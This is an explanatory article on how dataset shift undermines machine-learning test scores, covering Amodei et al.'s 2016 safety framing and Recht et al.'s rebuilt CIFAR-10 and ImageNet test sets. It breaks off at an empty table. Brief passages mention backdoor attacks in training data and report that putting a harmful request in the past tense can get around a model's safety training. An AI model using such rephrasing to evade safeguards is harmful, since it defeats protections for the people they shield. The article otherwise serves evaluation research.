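# How dataset shift and changes to test data undermine machine-learning evaluation results

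## What a test score claims, and which changes in data can make the claim false

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a machine-learning model and the data to which the model is later applied. Such a model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Dataset shift matters for evaluation because most published claims about these models rest on test scores, and each score comes from one particular collection of data.

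Here, a model is a function that takes an input x (a photograph, a set of blood readings, an exam question) and returns an answer. Developers fit it to training data, which consists of inputs paired with their correct answers, or labels, y. They then run it on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of the fitting, and count how many it gets right. A benchmark is a test set that many groups share, with a fixed scoring rule and usually a public ranking.

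### From the test items to the population behind them

A test score is useful mainly as evidence of how a model will perform on new inputs. To connect the two, statisticians imagine a distribution D, a random process that produces examples together with their correct answers. The population loss, L(D), is the probability that the model gets a fresh example from D wrong. The test loss, L(S), is the share of items in the test set S that it gets wrong, and accuracy is one minus the loss. Evaluators usually do not know D, so they measure L(S) and assume that L(D) is close to it, as *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) explains. Nearly all empirical evaluation in machine learning depends on that assumption.

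Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions that together suffice for a test score to be a fair estimate of a model's performance on the population. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them, and the items must be independent draws from a single distribution, with enough of them in the test set. By the law of large numbers, the test loss then approaches the population loss as the number of items grows, and the remaining error is easy to bound. With 10,000 items, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way.

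An evaluator can check the number of items by arithmetic. Whether the items are independent of the model depends on their history, which is often unknown. The remaining condition, that the items come from one distribution, is not directly testable, as Freiesleben and Zezulka note. It also doesn't specify which distribution. Ten thousand independent draws from the wrong distribution give a precise estimate of the model's performance on that distribution, but not on the one the evaluator cares about.

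*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a startup that made this mistake while developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The company had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students as the healthy comparison group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. Testing on a held-out part of the sample would only have confirmed the near-perfect score.

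Even with a well-made test set, evaluators may want to measure either of two things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions, and it carries more uncertainty because the benchmark's questions are then treated as a random sample. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of that work, two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. We can therefore be confident that one model beat another on a given test without knowing whether it is better at similar questions in general.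 Which questions count as similar again depends on D.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write p(x, y) for the probability that the distribution produces input x with correct answer y. Dataset shift, in the definition of Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, is any case in which this joint probability differs between two sets of data. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it into factors:

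p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x) = p(x | y) · p(y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct answer given the input x, and p(x | y) is the probability of the input given the answer. The main types of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. For example, a developer might train a program on photographs to tell cats from dogs, and users might then give it cartoons. The inputs look different, but the correct label for a drawing of a cat is still "cat".

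In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. For a program that infers diseases (y) from symptoms (x), this happens when an epidemic makes one disease much more common without changing the symptoms it causes.

In concept shift, p(y | x) changes. The everyday name for a soft drink varies across the United States, so a program that learned the right word in one region will use the wrong word for the same drink in another.

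Let a(x) be the probability that the model answers input x correctly. Population accuracy is the average of a(x), weighted by how often each x occurs. Covariate shift changes only the weights, not a(x), so accuracy falls if the new data contain more of the inputs on which the model was already weak, and stays the same if the model is equally accurate on all inputs.

Label shift works the same way, except that the mix of answers changes instead of the mix of inputs. Suppose a diagnostic program correctly identifies 90% of sick people and 70% of healthy ones. It scores 80% on a test set with equal numbers of each. In a clinic where one visitor in ten is sick, it scores 72%, although its accuracy on each group is unchanged.

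Concept shift changes a(x) directly, and reweighting old results cannot measure the change. In the textbook chapter's extreme example, the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight. Every answer that used to be correct is now wrong, but the pictures look the same, so nobody could discover the change from the inputs alone.

These categories overlap more than the algebra suggests. Under label shift, p(y | x) usually changes too, since a cough is more likely to mean influenza when influenza is common. A change can be both covariate shift and label shift only when the input fully determines the label. Moreno-Torres and colleagues therefore add a condition about causes. They reserve covariate shift for problems in which the input causes the label, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift for problems in which the label causes the input, as a disease produces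 symptoms. The causal direction is a good guide to which shift to expect, though the accuracy calculations do not depend on it.

The terminology has also been inconsistent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found published definitions of covariate shift that contradict each other, including one under which p(y | x) must change. They also set aside cases in which both factors change at once, partly because they considered them rare and partly because they considered them too hard to solve. Such cases seem unlikely to be rare for systems in use, since the patients, disease rates and diagnostic criteria may all differ when a diagnostic program is moved to another country.

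### Levels, rankings and trends

People use test scores to make at least three kinds of claim. A level claim is about how well one model does ("this system reads 95% of such scans correctly"). A ranking claim is about which models are better than others. A trend claim is about how fast models improve, such as how many points a new release gains over its predecessor. A change in the data can make any one of these claims false while the others remain true.

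Take two invented models and a benchmark with easy and hard items.

| Model | Easy items | Hard items | Score with 80% easy items | Score with 50% easy items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 84.0% | 67.5% |
| B | 88% | 60% | 82.4% | 74.0% |

When 80% of the test items are easy, model A leads model B by 1.6 percentage points. When half are easy, B leads by 6.5. Only the mix of items changed, while the models and the correct answers stayed the same, so this is covariate shift in its simplest form. If w is the share of easy items, A's lead in percentage points is 27w − 20, which reaches zero when about 74% of the items are easy. B would therefore win on a test with 73% easy items, and A would win on one with 75%.

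Changing the mix undermines claims about the level of performance whether or not the ranking changes, since A loses 16.5 points between the two mixes and B loses 8.4. The ranking reverses only because each model is better at one kind of item. If B had been better at both kinds, A could not have scored higher than B on any mix of the same items. The change also affects claims about trends. If B were A's successor, the developer would appear to have gone slightly backwards on the first mix and to have made a large advance on the second.

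*AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether language models can judge how urgently a patient needs care, using cases from several sources. Leaving out one source at a time changed individual models' accuracy by up to 13.5 points, and giving each level of urgency equal weight lowered every model's accuracy. The models' rankings were more stable. Across these changes, their agreement with the original order ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, though removing one source moved a model by five places.

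The top-ranked model can change even when the overall ranking barely does. In *BenchScope* (2026), a study of how much independent information a suite of benchmarks contains, removing one of six benchmarks left the ranking almost intact (τ = 0.946), but the leading model dropped to fourth. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that sampling the questions differently can also reverse the preference between two particular models while the broad order persists. The ranking claim "Model A is the best" is therefore riskier than the ranking claim "the models near the top are better than those near the bottom".

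### Splitting a difference between two test losses

Suppose now that a model has been on the market for some time and someone tests it again on new data, with a worse result. The explanation could be a different distribution, but it need not be. Recht and colleagues separate the possibilities with an identity. Let S be the old test set and D its distribution, and let S′ and D′ be the new ones. Then, for any one model,

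L(S) − L(S′) = (L(S) − L(D)) + (L(D) − L(D′)) + (L(D′) − L(S′))

The identity always holds because L(D) and L(D′) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. It is useful because of what the three brackets mean.

L(S) − L(D) is the adaptivity gap. It is negative when the model does better on the items in S than on the distribution D, which happens if developers tuned the model's settings using its score on S. The extreme case is training on the test items themselves. The difference also includes chance variation from the original draw of S, which is the only contributor if nobody adapted the model to S.

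L(D) − L(D′) is the distribution gap, the effect of changing from one data-producing process to another. It includes the effects of all types of dataset shift, but not the effects of chance.

L(D′) − L(S′) is the sampling gap, which Recht and colleagues call the generalization gap. The model was developed without S′, so its loss on S′ can differ from its loss on D′ only because the items in S′ were chosen at random.

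An evaluator observes only two of the quantities, L(S) and L(S′). The sampling gap is unknown but can be bounded. For 10,000 items, it is at most about one point either way at 95% confidence and two points at 99.99%, so sampling error does not explain a ten-point drop on a test set that size. The same bound is much less useful for ranking models with close scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest in which 160 submitted models predicted how teenagers from a long-running American survey were faring at age 15. When researchers repeatedly resampled the evaluation data, the winner for school grades changed in more than half of the resamples.

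The other two gaps are harder to estimate because both contain L(D), the model's true error on the old distribution. Suppose a model's error is 10% on the old test set and 18% on a large new one. Its true error on the old distribution may have been 10%, and the new distribution may be harder. Or its true error may have been 18% on both distributions, and tuning lowered the measured error on the old test set by eight points. Either explanation fits both results, but the difference matters to anyone who relied on the published score, because that score was accurate for the old distribution only in the first case.

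A fresh sample from D would show how much of the drop came from adaptivity and how much from the distribution gap. Recht and colleagues note that such a sample would exist if the makers of a benchmark had collected extra data, split it all at random and hidden one part for several years. They knew of no such reserve for the two image benchmarks they studied, so they compared many models instead. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning against the same test items, so if adaptivity were the cause, later models should lose more accuracy on new data. On the rebuilt test sets, the later models lost less, and Recht and colleagues took this as evidence that the distribution gap accounted for most of the drop. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because newer models may also be more accurate on harder images, which would hide some growth in adaptivity.

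### Validity as a property of the claim

All this suggests judging a benchmark by whether it supports a particular claim, rather than asking whether it is good in general. Psychologists who study testing reached that view long ago. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl from 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." On this account, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. Some researchers instead treat validity as a property of the measuring instrument, but Cronbach and Meehl's view suits the problem of changing data well, because the same score can support one claim and fail to support another.

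Freiesleben and Zezulka turn the idea into a procedure in which evaluators state the inference they intend to draw, specify the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. They sort inferences into five kinds.

| Inference | What someone concludes from the scores | Conditions |
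|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The score or rank holds for further data of the same kind | Test data independent of the model; independent draws from one distribution; enough items |
| Extrapolation | It also holds on other relevant benchmarks | Robust performance across related problems and distributions; scores informative across metrics |
| Conceptualization | It holds for the task in general, such as classifying images | The problem captures the task; the data represent its classes; the metric reflects performance |
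| Predictability | The best score marks the limit of what any model could achieve | Diverse enough models and enough data; the data include the relevant features |
| Decision | A rule based on the score should guide action | The rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair across subgroups and has no harmful systemic effects |

These conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. Some reuse of a test set, for example, can be tolerable if the evaluator accepts wider error bounds. The table also shows which step a given change affects. Adaptivity undermines generalization, the first step. Dataset shift typically leaves generalization intact but breaks extrapolation, so a score can be a sound estimate of performance on its own distribution and still be of very little use for predicting performance on a user's data.

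For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was the leading benchmark in computer vision, Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that claims about absolute error rates do not transfer reliably to other image-classification problems, but claims about rankings mostly do. This supports using ImageNet to track engineering progress. It is less clear how far the finding supports using language-model benchmarks in the same way. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that evaluators no longer know what data a language model was trained on, so a weaker model may score higher because it was trained on more material similar to the test.

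Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish between claims about a criterion and claims about a construct. A criterion is something an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in a linear algebra textbook. A construct is an abstraction, such as mathematical reasoning. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the claim that it has "human-expert-level mathematical reasoning" needs much more evidence than the claim that it can solve the textbook exercises, because it goes further beyond what was tested. Their framework has five forms of validity. Content validity (whether the items cover the relevant cases) and external validity (whether the result carries over to other settings) require attention for every claim. Dataset shift threatens external validity. Criterion validity (whether one score predicts another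 measurable outcome) and construct validity (whether the test captures the intended abstraction) become especially important when the claim is about something other than what the evaluator measured. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the test.

The two frameworks agree on most things, but Salaudeen and colleagues allow an evaluator to use olympiad scores to predict textbook scores without a settled theory of mathematical reasoning, as long as the predictions are reliable. This is practical advice, and probably how most people choose a model. However, the correlation between the two scores was found on particular models and items, so it may not hold when the data change. For example, it could disappear in new models trained heavily on olympiad problems.

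The evidence a claim needs also depends on who will act on it. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* contrasts a relative score, which guides developers, with an absolute score, which is meant to justify trust in a system. A developer who misreads a relative score loses a training cycle. If a regulator or a hospital accepts a level that does not hold for its own population, the harm usually falls on people who had no part in the measurement. Developers can often work with ranking claims, but deployment decisions need level claims, which a change of data can more easily make false.

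A test score can fail to support the claim made from it even when the data haven't changed. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement does not prove that any one test is bad, because two tests may define a vague concept in different but defensible ways. But if BBQ accuracy mostly reflects reasoning, a perfect new sample from the same distribution would reproduce the scores without making the claim about bias any better supported.

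## What Amodei et al. said about distributional change in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed dataset shift, which statisticians had already been studying for years, among five research problems about accidents. Amodei, Olah and colleagues defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They wanted problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately.

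Amodei et al. sorted the five problems by where the design goes wrong. In the first group, the designer gives the system the wrong objective. In the second, the designer has the right objective but cannot practically check it often. Distributional change belongs to a third group, in which the objective is correct but the system makes bad decisions because it learned from too little data or badly chosen data.

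Amodei et al. use a fictional cleaning robot as their running example. If it learned its job on factory floors, it may use harsh cleaning materials that work well there but do a lot of harm in an office. The office may also contain pets, a kind of input the robot has never encountered, and it may try to wash them with soap. The cleaning materials could be a case of concept shift if the robot perceives only the stain and not the building, because the right response to the same input would then differ between the factory and the office.

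### Two goals for a model on unfamiliar data

In the paper's formal setting, developers train a model on a distribution p₀ and deploy it on a possibly different distribution p\*. Amodei and colleagues call p\* the test distribution, which can confuse readers because an ordinary held-out test set comes from p₀. Developers usually have plenty of labelled examples from p₀ but few or none from p\*.

On p\*, the model should often perform well, and when it performs badly it should be able to detect this, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. A system can detect its poor performance even if it rarely performs well. On completely unfamiliar data, it may be unable to answer correctly but could still report that its error rate is probably high.

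Amodei et al. gave the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does very poorly on noisy ones yet often assigns high confidence to its wrong transcriptions. Some of the authors had seen this in systems they trained themselves.

Errors made with high confidence are worse than errors made with low confidence, because people and other safeguards rely on the confidence to catch mistakes. Suppose a diagnostic program refers its less confident answers to a doctor, and at a new hospital it gets 20 of every 100 cases wrong. If its confidence drops on the unfamiliar cases, the doctor might catch 16 of the errors, and four would reach patients. If its confidence stays high and the doctor catches only two, 18 would reach patients. The program's accuracy is 80% in both situations, so an accuracy score doesn't show the difference.

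The risk grows when a system acts without a person checking its conclusions first. In another of the paper's examples, an autonomous agent wrongly but confidently concludes that a region is short of electricity and overloads the grid. Safety checks that are themselves trained models can fail in the same way. A vehicle that uses its own vision system to check whether the route is clear has little protection if new conditions have made that system unreliable.

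### What each family of methods assumes

The paper groups existing methods by how much they assume about the data. Those that assume the most require a well-specified model family, one that contains the true relation between inputs and answers. If developers also assume covariate shift, so that p₀(y | x) = p\*(y | x), they can reweight their labelled examples to resemble p\*, though this is unreliable unless the two distributions are close. Alternatively, they can use the fact that a well-specified family contains one model that is best under both distributions, which leaves only the uncertainty from limited training data.

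In practice, model families are often misspecified. If someone fits a straight line to a curve, the best line for one range of inputs may fit another range poorly. Very flexible models such as large neural networks reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a finite amount of data only lets a learner choose among rules up to some level of complexity, and the true rule may be more complex.

Amodei and colleagues mainly object to the covariate-shift assumption, which they call "very strong" and "also untestable". Testing it would require the missing labels from p\*. For example, a hospital might adopt a program for reading scans and collect 100,000 unlabelled scans of its own. Its doctors may use the same diagnostic criteria as the hospital that supplied the training data, or they may count more borderline cases as disease. The program's accuracy would differ between these two situations,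 even though the scans, its answers and its confidence would be identical.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) make this argument in general form in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. If one variable is unobserved, then without further restrictions infinitely many joint distributions fit the observed data equally well, and collecting more data of the same kind cannot identify the right one. They discuss hidden personal qualities, such as a job applicant's diligence, but missing labels are unobserved in the same sense.

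Amodei and colleagues consider it particularly troubling for safety that the assumption cannot be tested, because it may fail without anyone noticing. This objection applies fully only when there are no labels at all. Even a few hundred labelled cases from the new hospital would reveal a large change in the criteria.

Developers can instead make other assumptions, such as label shift, which is easier to test. If label shift holds, the new inputs must be a mixture of the kinds of input associated with each answer before the shift, so unlabelled data can disprove it by showing that no such mixture fits. But methods based on these assumptions need a model of how the inputs arise, and they are even more fragile when that model is wrong.

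A second family of methods uses partially specified models, which make assumptions about some aspects of the data and leave the rest open. The paper's example is a linear regression,

y = ⟨w\*, x⟩ + v, with E[v | x] = 0

Here ⟨w\*, x⟩ is a weighted sum of the inputs, and v is noise that averages zero at every value of x. These assumptions are enough to determine the weights w\*, and the same weights minimise the squared error even if the distribution of x changes. The example still assumes that the average answer for a given input stays the same under p\*. This is a weaker assumption than full covariate shift, but it is no easier to check without labels.

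Econometricians had developed most of these tools, and Amodei and colleagues were unsure whether the tools would scale to complex tasks. They also included unsupervised risk estimation in this family because it models only a system's errors and estimates their rate from unlabelled data.

The third approach is to train on many distributions and hope that a model that works on all of them will also work on a new one. One author had found that this helped in speech recognition. The approach still requires stress tests on data substantially unlike any of the training sets, and a way to recognise inputs too novel for a good prediction.

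Today's language models most closely resemble this third approach, since developers train them on very broad mixtures of text. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the mixture is usually opaque, so it is hard to state exactly which target distributions it covers. The 2016 setting assumes that p₀ is known.

A system that detects a problem must also decide what to do next. It can ask a person, but it may not be clear what to ask, or there may be no time. An agent that can act has more options, such as moving closer to a speaker it cannot hear well or trying a risky chemical reaction in a controlled setting first. Amodei and colleagues thought researchers had mostly not explored these options.

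### The brittle contract

The paper also borrows the idea of a contract from software engineering, where a component guarantees a result if its inputs meet certain conditions. Amodei and colleagues call the implicit contract of most machine-learning systems extremely brittle, because the systems "only necessarily perform well if the training and test distributions are identical". That condition is hard to check and rarely true. When it fails, the system may still perform well, but the contract gives no reason to expect it.

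Amodei et al. therefore wanted weaker contracts that are easier to reason about. A partially specified model needs the two distributions to match only in the aspects it specifies. Reachability analysis, a method from control engineering, lets a system optimize performance only while a known conservative policy could still return it to a safe region. This guarantees less about performance in exchange for a stronger limit on the worst outcome, which is often what matters in an unfamiliar situation.

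### From deployed models to published scores

Amodei and colleagues are concerned here with models that fail silently in use. They do not discuss benchmarks whose makers have corrected, reworded or replaced items, so their paper is not direct evidence about such changes. Applying the contract to test scores is an inference, though a short one. A score on held-out data from p₀ estimates performance under p₀, so if good performance is guaranteed only under p₀, the score is evidence of it only under that distribution. Changed test items come from another distribution, p\*, and the old score doesn't establish how the model will do on them.

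Later work supports the inference for deployed systems. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the domain as part of the claim, so extending a result for automated driving to other roads, weather or traffic requires further evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists a match between test inputs and deployment inputs as one of three requirements for any safety evaluation. Mukundan and colleagues come closest to covering both cases. They list under external validity both the lower accuracy that Recht and colleagues found on newly collected ImageNet-style images and changes in the population a deployed system serves.

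The analogy is limited because a revised benchmark normally comes with correct answers, so the lack of labels that made the 2016 problem so hard mostly disappears. Anyone with access to an old model can rerun it on the revised benchmark. A silent failure is then likely only when people compare old scores with new ones without rerunning the old models.

The other limit is that a model's failures depend largely on its training data, but whether its score carries over depends on the test data. A language model trained on both medical exams and patients' messages may answer the messages well, but a high exam score would not show that it does.

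### The experiments they proposed

The most specific proposal was a challenge to train a state-of-the-art speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that it is well calibrated on other test sets, such as noisy or accented speech, without getting worse on the original data. A well-calibrated system is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The recogniser may transcribe difficult recordings badly, as long as its confidence is correspondingly low.

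Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, ran a similar test on Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser. They played it 400 sentences at 29 noise levels. Word errors started to rise quickly once the noise was louder than the speech, but calibration stayed fairly stable until the noise was about 5 to 10 decibels louder. Over that range, Whisper came close to meeting the challenge, because its confidence fell along with its accuracy.

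In heavier noise, however, when the noise was 5 to 18 decibels louder than the speech, 11.1% of tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong despite a confidence above 70%. Huo and colleagues reduced this to 6.6% by adding a small network that lowers the confidence of suspicious tokens, but they had trained the network on speech mixed with the same type of artificial noise. The 2016 challenge is harder because the developers would not have seen the new conditions in advance.

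More broadly, Amodei and colleagues proposed developing a method that could consistently estimate, or at least bound, a model's performance on new distributions. They wrote that success across speech, sentiment analysis and computer vision would inspire confidence in such a method. This is the paper's most important proposal for evaluation, because the method would provide a figure for the data in question instead of a score that can be relied on only if nothing has changed.

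Amodei et al.'s request is in some tension with their objection to untestable assumptions. Without labels or any assumption about how inputs relate to answers, no method can guarantee a useful bound, as the hospital example shows. A researcher can instead offer a bound that depends on a stated assumption, or a method with a good record on many past shifts.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) takes the first approach. It bounds a language model's performance under shifts in variables that the model cannot capture from the text, using the strength of those variables and no labels from the target data. The bound is therefore only as trustworthy as the judgement about that strength. This is still better than assuming that such variables don't exist, because readers can see the assumption and dispute it.

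Last, Amodei et al. proposed an environment in which an agent has to interpret speech as part of a larger task and respond sensibly to its own estimates of its transcription errors.

### How later work placed the problem

Researchers first treated distributional change as a question of competence. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small grid-based tasks for testing agents and divided them into specification problems, where the reward the agent receives differs from what the designer wants, and robustness problems, where the two are the same and the agent has to cope with a difficulty. It classed distributional shift as a robustness problem. In the task for distributional shift, an agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and for the test the bridge moves up or down by one cell. The agent trains on only one layout, because practice on many would make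 the test layout just another familiar example.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models from 2025 on text versions of these tasks. The lava task was the hardest of the robustness problems, with average scores between −54.7 and −6.5 against a maximum of about 40. In one failure, GPT-5-mini wrongly concluded that it was lined up with the gap and moved up while still beneath a lava tile. The models had no prior training on the original layout, so these results are better evidence of unreliable navigation than of a skill that failed to transfer.

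Later work has asked whether a system's goals, and not only its skills, carry over to new data. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) emphasizes goals because it considers a system that competently pursues a harmful goal more worrying than one that pursues a good goal badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps the two questions separate, as the 2016 paper did, and adds that a larger shift is not always more dangerous. A change confined to rare but consequential cases can matter a great deal while average performance stays the same.

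In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), Liu, Tang and colleagues criticise the 2016 paper for treating both distribution shift and safety too generally. They classify shifts by cause and match each cause to particular safety issues.

| Cause of shift | What changes | Matching safety issues |
|---|---|---|
| Individual selection bias | The inputs, but not their correct answers | Wider access to AI research, through smaller training sets |
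| Group selection bias | The proportions of groups among the inputs | Equal error rates across groups |
| Environmental change | How incidental features relate to the answer | Fairness, interpretability, alignment, backdoor attacks |
| Content change | How features of the input relate to each other | Interpretability |
| Generalized label shift | The shares of the answers, while some features stay stable for each answer | Equal rates of each type of error across groups |
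| Open-set label shift | Answers appear that were absent from training | Estimates of uncertainty |

Some of these links run in one direction, where a method for handling the shift also serves the safety goal. For example, giving small groups more weight in training tends to even out error rates. Other links run both ways because the two problems have the same definition. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. Mathematically, the pattern is a misleading feature like any other, so techniques for defending against attacks can also help with handling shift, and vice versa.

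The 2016 paper's example of a robot encountering a pet is a case of open-set label shift, in which the test data includes classes that were absent from training. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to label a monkey as one or the other unless it can report that it is uncertain. Most methods reject an answer when its uncertainty score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more new classes but also causes more false alarms.

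A change in environment can expose a failure of inner alignment, alignment researchers' term for the match between the objective that developers train for and the one the system learns. A driving agent that met traffic jams only in daytime may learn to associate jams with light, and then misjudge a jam at night. On this account, a distributional failure can also be a failure of objectives, so the two categories that Amodei and colleagues separated can overlap.

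The finer categories make it easier to choose a method, but they don't resolve the 2016 objection. Liu and colleagues define both kinds of selection bias by the condition that p(y | x) stays the same, so anyone who wants to use those rows must first know that it does. Some of the matches are also loose. For example, making training sets smaller may allow more people to study AI systems, but that is only distantly related to preventing accidents.

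More recent work applies the concern to evaluation itself. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that benchmark makers should treat distribution shift as a safety issue, not just a limit on performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between pre-release tests and real-world behaviour. In one of its examples, putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get around a model's safety training.

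The 2016 notation may be too simple for chatbots. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a user's next message can depend on the model's previous answer, the interface and the task, so the test distribution p\* depends partly on the system being tested. They think a tightly bounded workflow may justify assuming a definite distribution. For other uses, they recommend testing a range of plausible scenarios and making narrower claims.

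## Rebuilding a test set from the same source

In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most widely used benchmarks in image classification, by following the original procedures. Every model they tested scored lower on the new sets. A test set rebuilt with the same source, instructions and labels should give the same scores, apart from chance. Later work found a flaw in how they had matched the new images to the old ones, which probably explains most of the drop on ImageNet.

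### Repeating the original collection

CIFAR-10, published in 2009, consists of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as frog, truck and airplane. Its makers took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns, and paid students to pick out the suitable ones. They had not used up the pictures for any of these nouns, so Recht and colleagues could take more from the same collection.

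They first traced each CIFAR-10 image to its search term, then gave the new test set the same mix of terms. They had to match the mix because the classes are less uniform than their names suggest. The most common search term for airplanes, for example, is "stealth bomber". One author selected about 9,000 candidates by following the students' original instructions, and a second removed any that were unclear. After a final check for near-duplicates of the old images, the new test set, now known as CIFAR-10.1, contained 2,000 images.

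ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, took more work to replicate. The original team had collected photographs from sources such as the photo-sharing site Flickr and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check that each photograph showed the right object. Recht and colleagues collected Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period and reused the original instructions and task format. Their new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images. It replicates ImageNet's validation set because most papers report their results on that part.

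Both new sets are smaller than the originals. Larger sets would have given slightly more precise scores, but building them might have used up the good pictures and left harder ones.

### Lower scores in almost the same order

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table lists a few of the models from best to worst.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Rank, old → new |
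|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 → 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 27 → 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 → 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
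| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

The models' ranking barely changed on the new test set. PNASNet lost first place on ImageNet, but only to models whose new scores are within sampling error of its own. Claims about absolute accuracy held up much less well. The leading ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses, fell from 96% to 90%, a difference that had taken about five years to gain in the annual ImageNet competition.

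A straight line predicts the new scores from the old ones quite well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

For two models that originally scored 90% and 95%, the linear fit for CIFAR-10 predicts scores of 79.4% and 87.9% on the new images, which widens the gap from 5 points to about 8.5. The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet.

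These slopes are the main evidence against a growing adaptivity gap, which would have tended to push them below 1. The better models lost less accuracy, but only when the loss is measured in percentage points. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features model's did not quite double. It is therefore debatable whether better models are also more robust. The argument against a growing adaptivity gap is sounder, because it depends only on accuracy on new images continuing to rise, which it did.

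Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning to the original test set had inflated all models' scores about equally. If it had raised every ImageNet score by about ten points, the models would have kept the same ranking, and higher old scores would still have gone with higher new ones. Detecting this would probably require unreleased data from the original collection, which neither benchmark seems to have.

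They also tested several more mundane explanations on CIFAR-10. About 8% of the original test images were near-duplicates of training images, and models get almost all of these right, but removing them would lower a 93% score only to about 92.4%. Retuning a VGG network's settings for the new images raised its accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8%. Nine graduate students labelled the hardest images from both sets and did slightly better on the new ones, so the images the models get wrong do not seem to be unusually hard for people.

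Two other checks give some evidence against the idea that the new images come from a different distribution. Adding half of the new images to the training data hardly helped, and networks trained to tell old images from new were right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. But neither check is very powerful, because the first added only about 1,000 images to 50,000 and the second trained its networks on only 3,200. Both could miss a small difference in difficulty that still lowers a model's accuracy by several percentage points.

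### Selection frequency

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues found that an image's selection frequency strongly affects accuracy. They showed Mechanical Turk workers grids of 48 photographs and asked them to tick every one that contained a given object, such as a throne. At least ten workers saw each image, and its selection frequency is the share of them who ticked it. The grids also included some of the original ImageNet photographs, so the researchers could measure old and new images in the same way.

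They then drew three test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, with ten images per class in each, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand. The sets differ only in the rule for choosing among the candidates:

| Rule | What it selects | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
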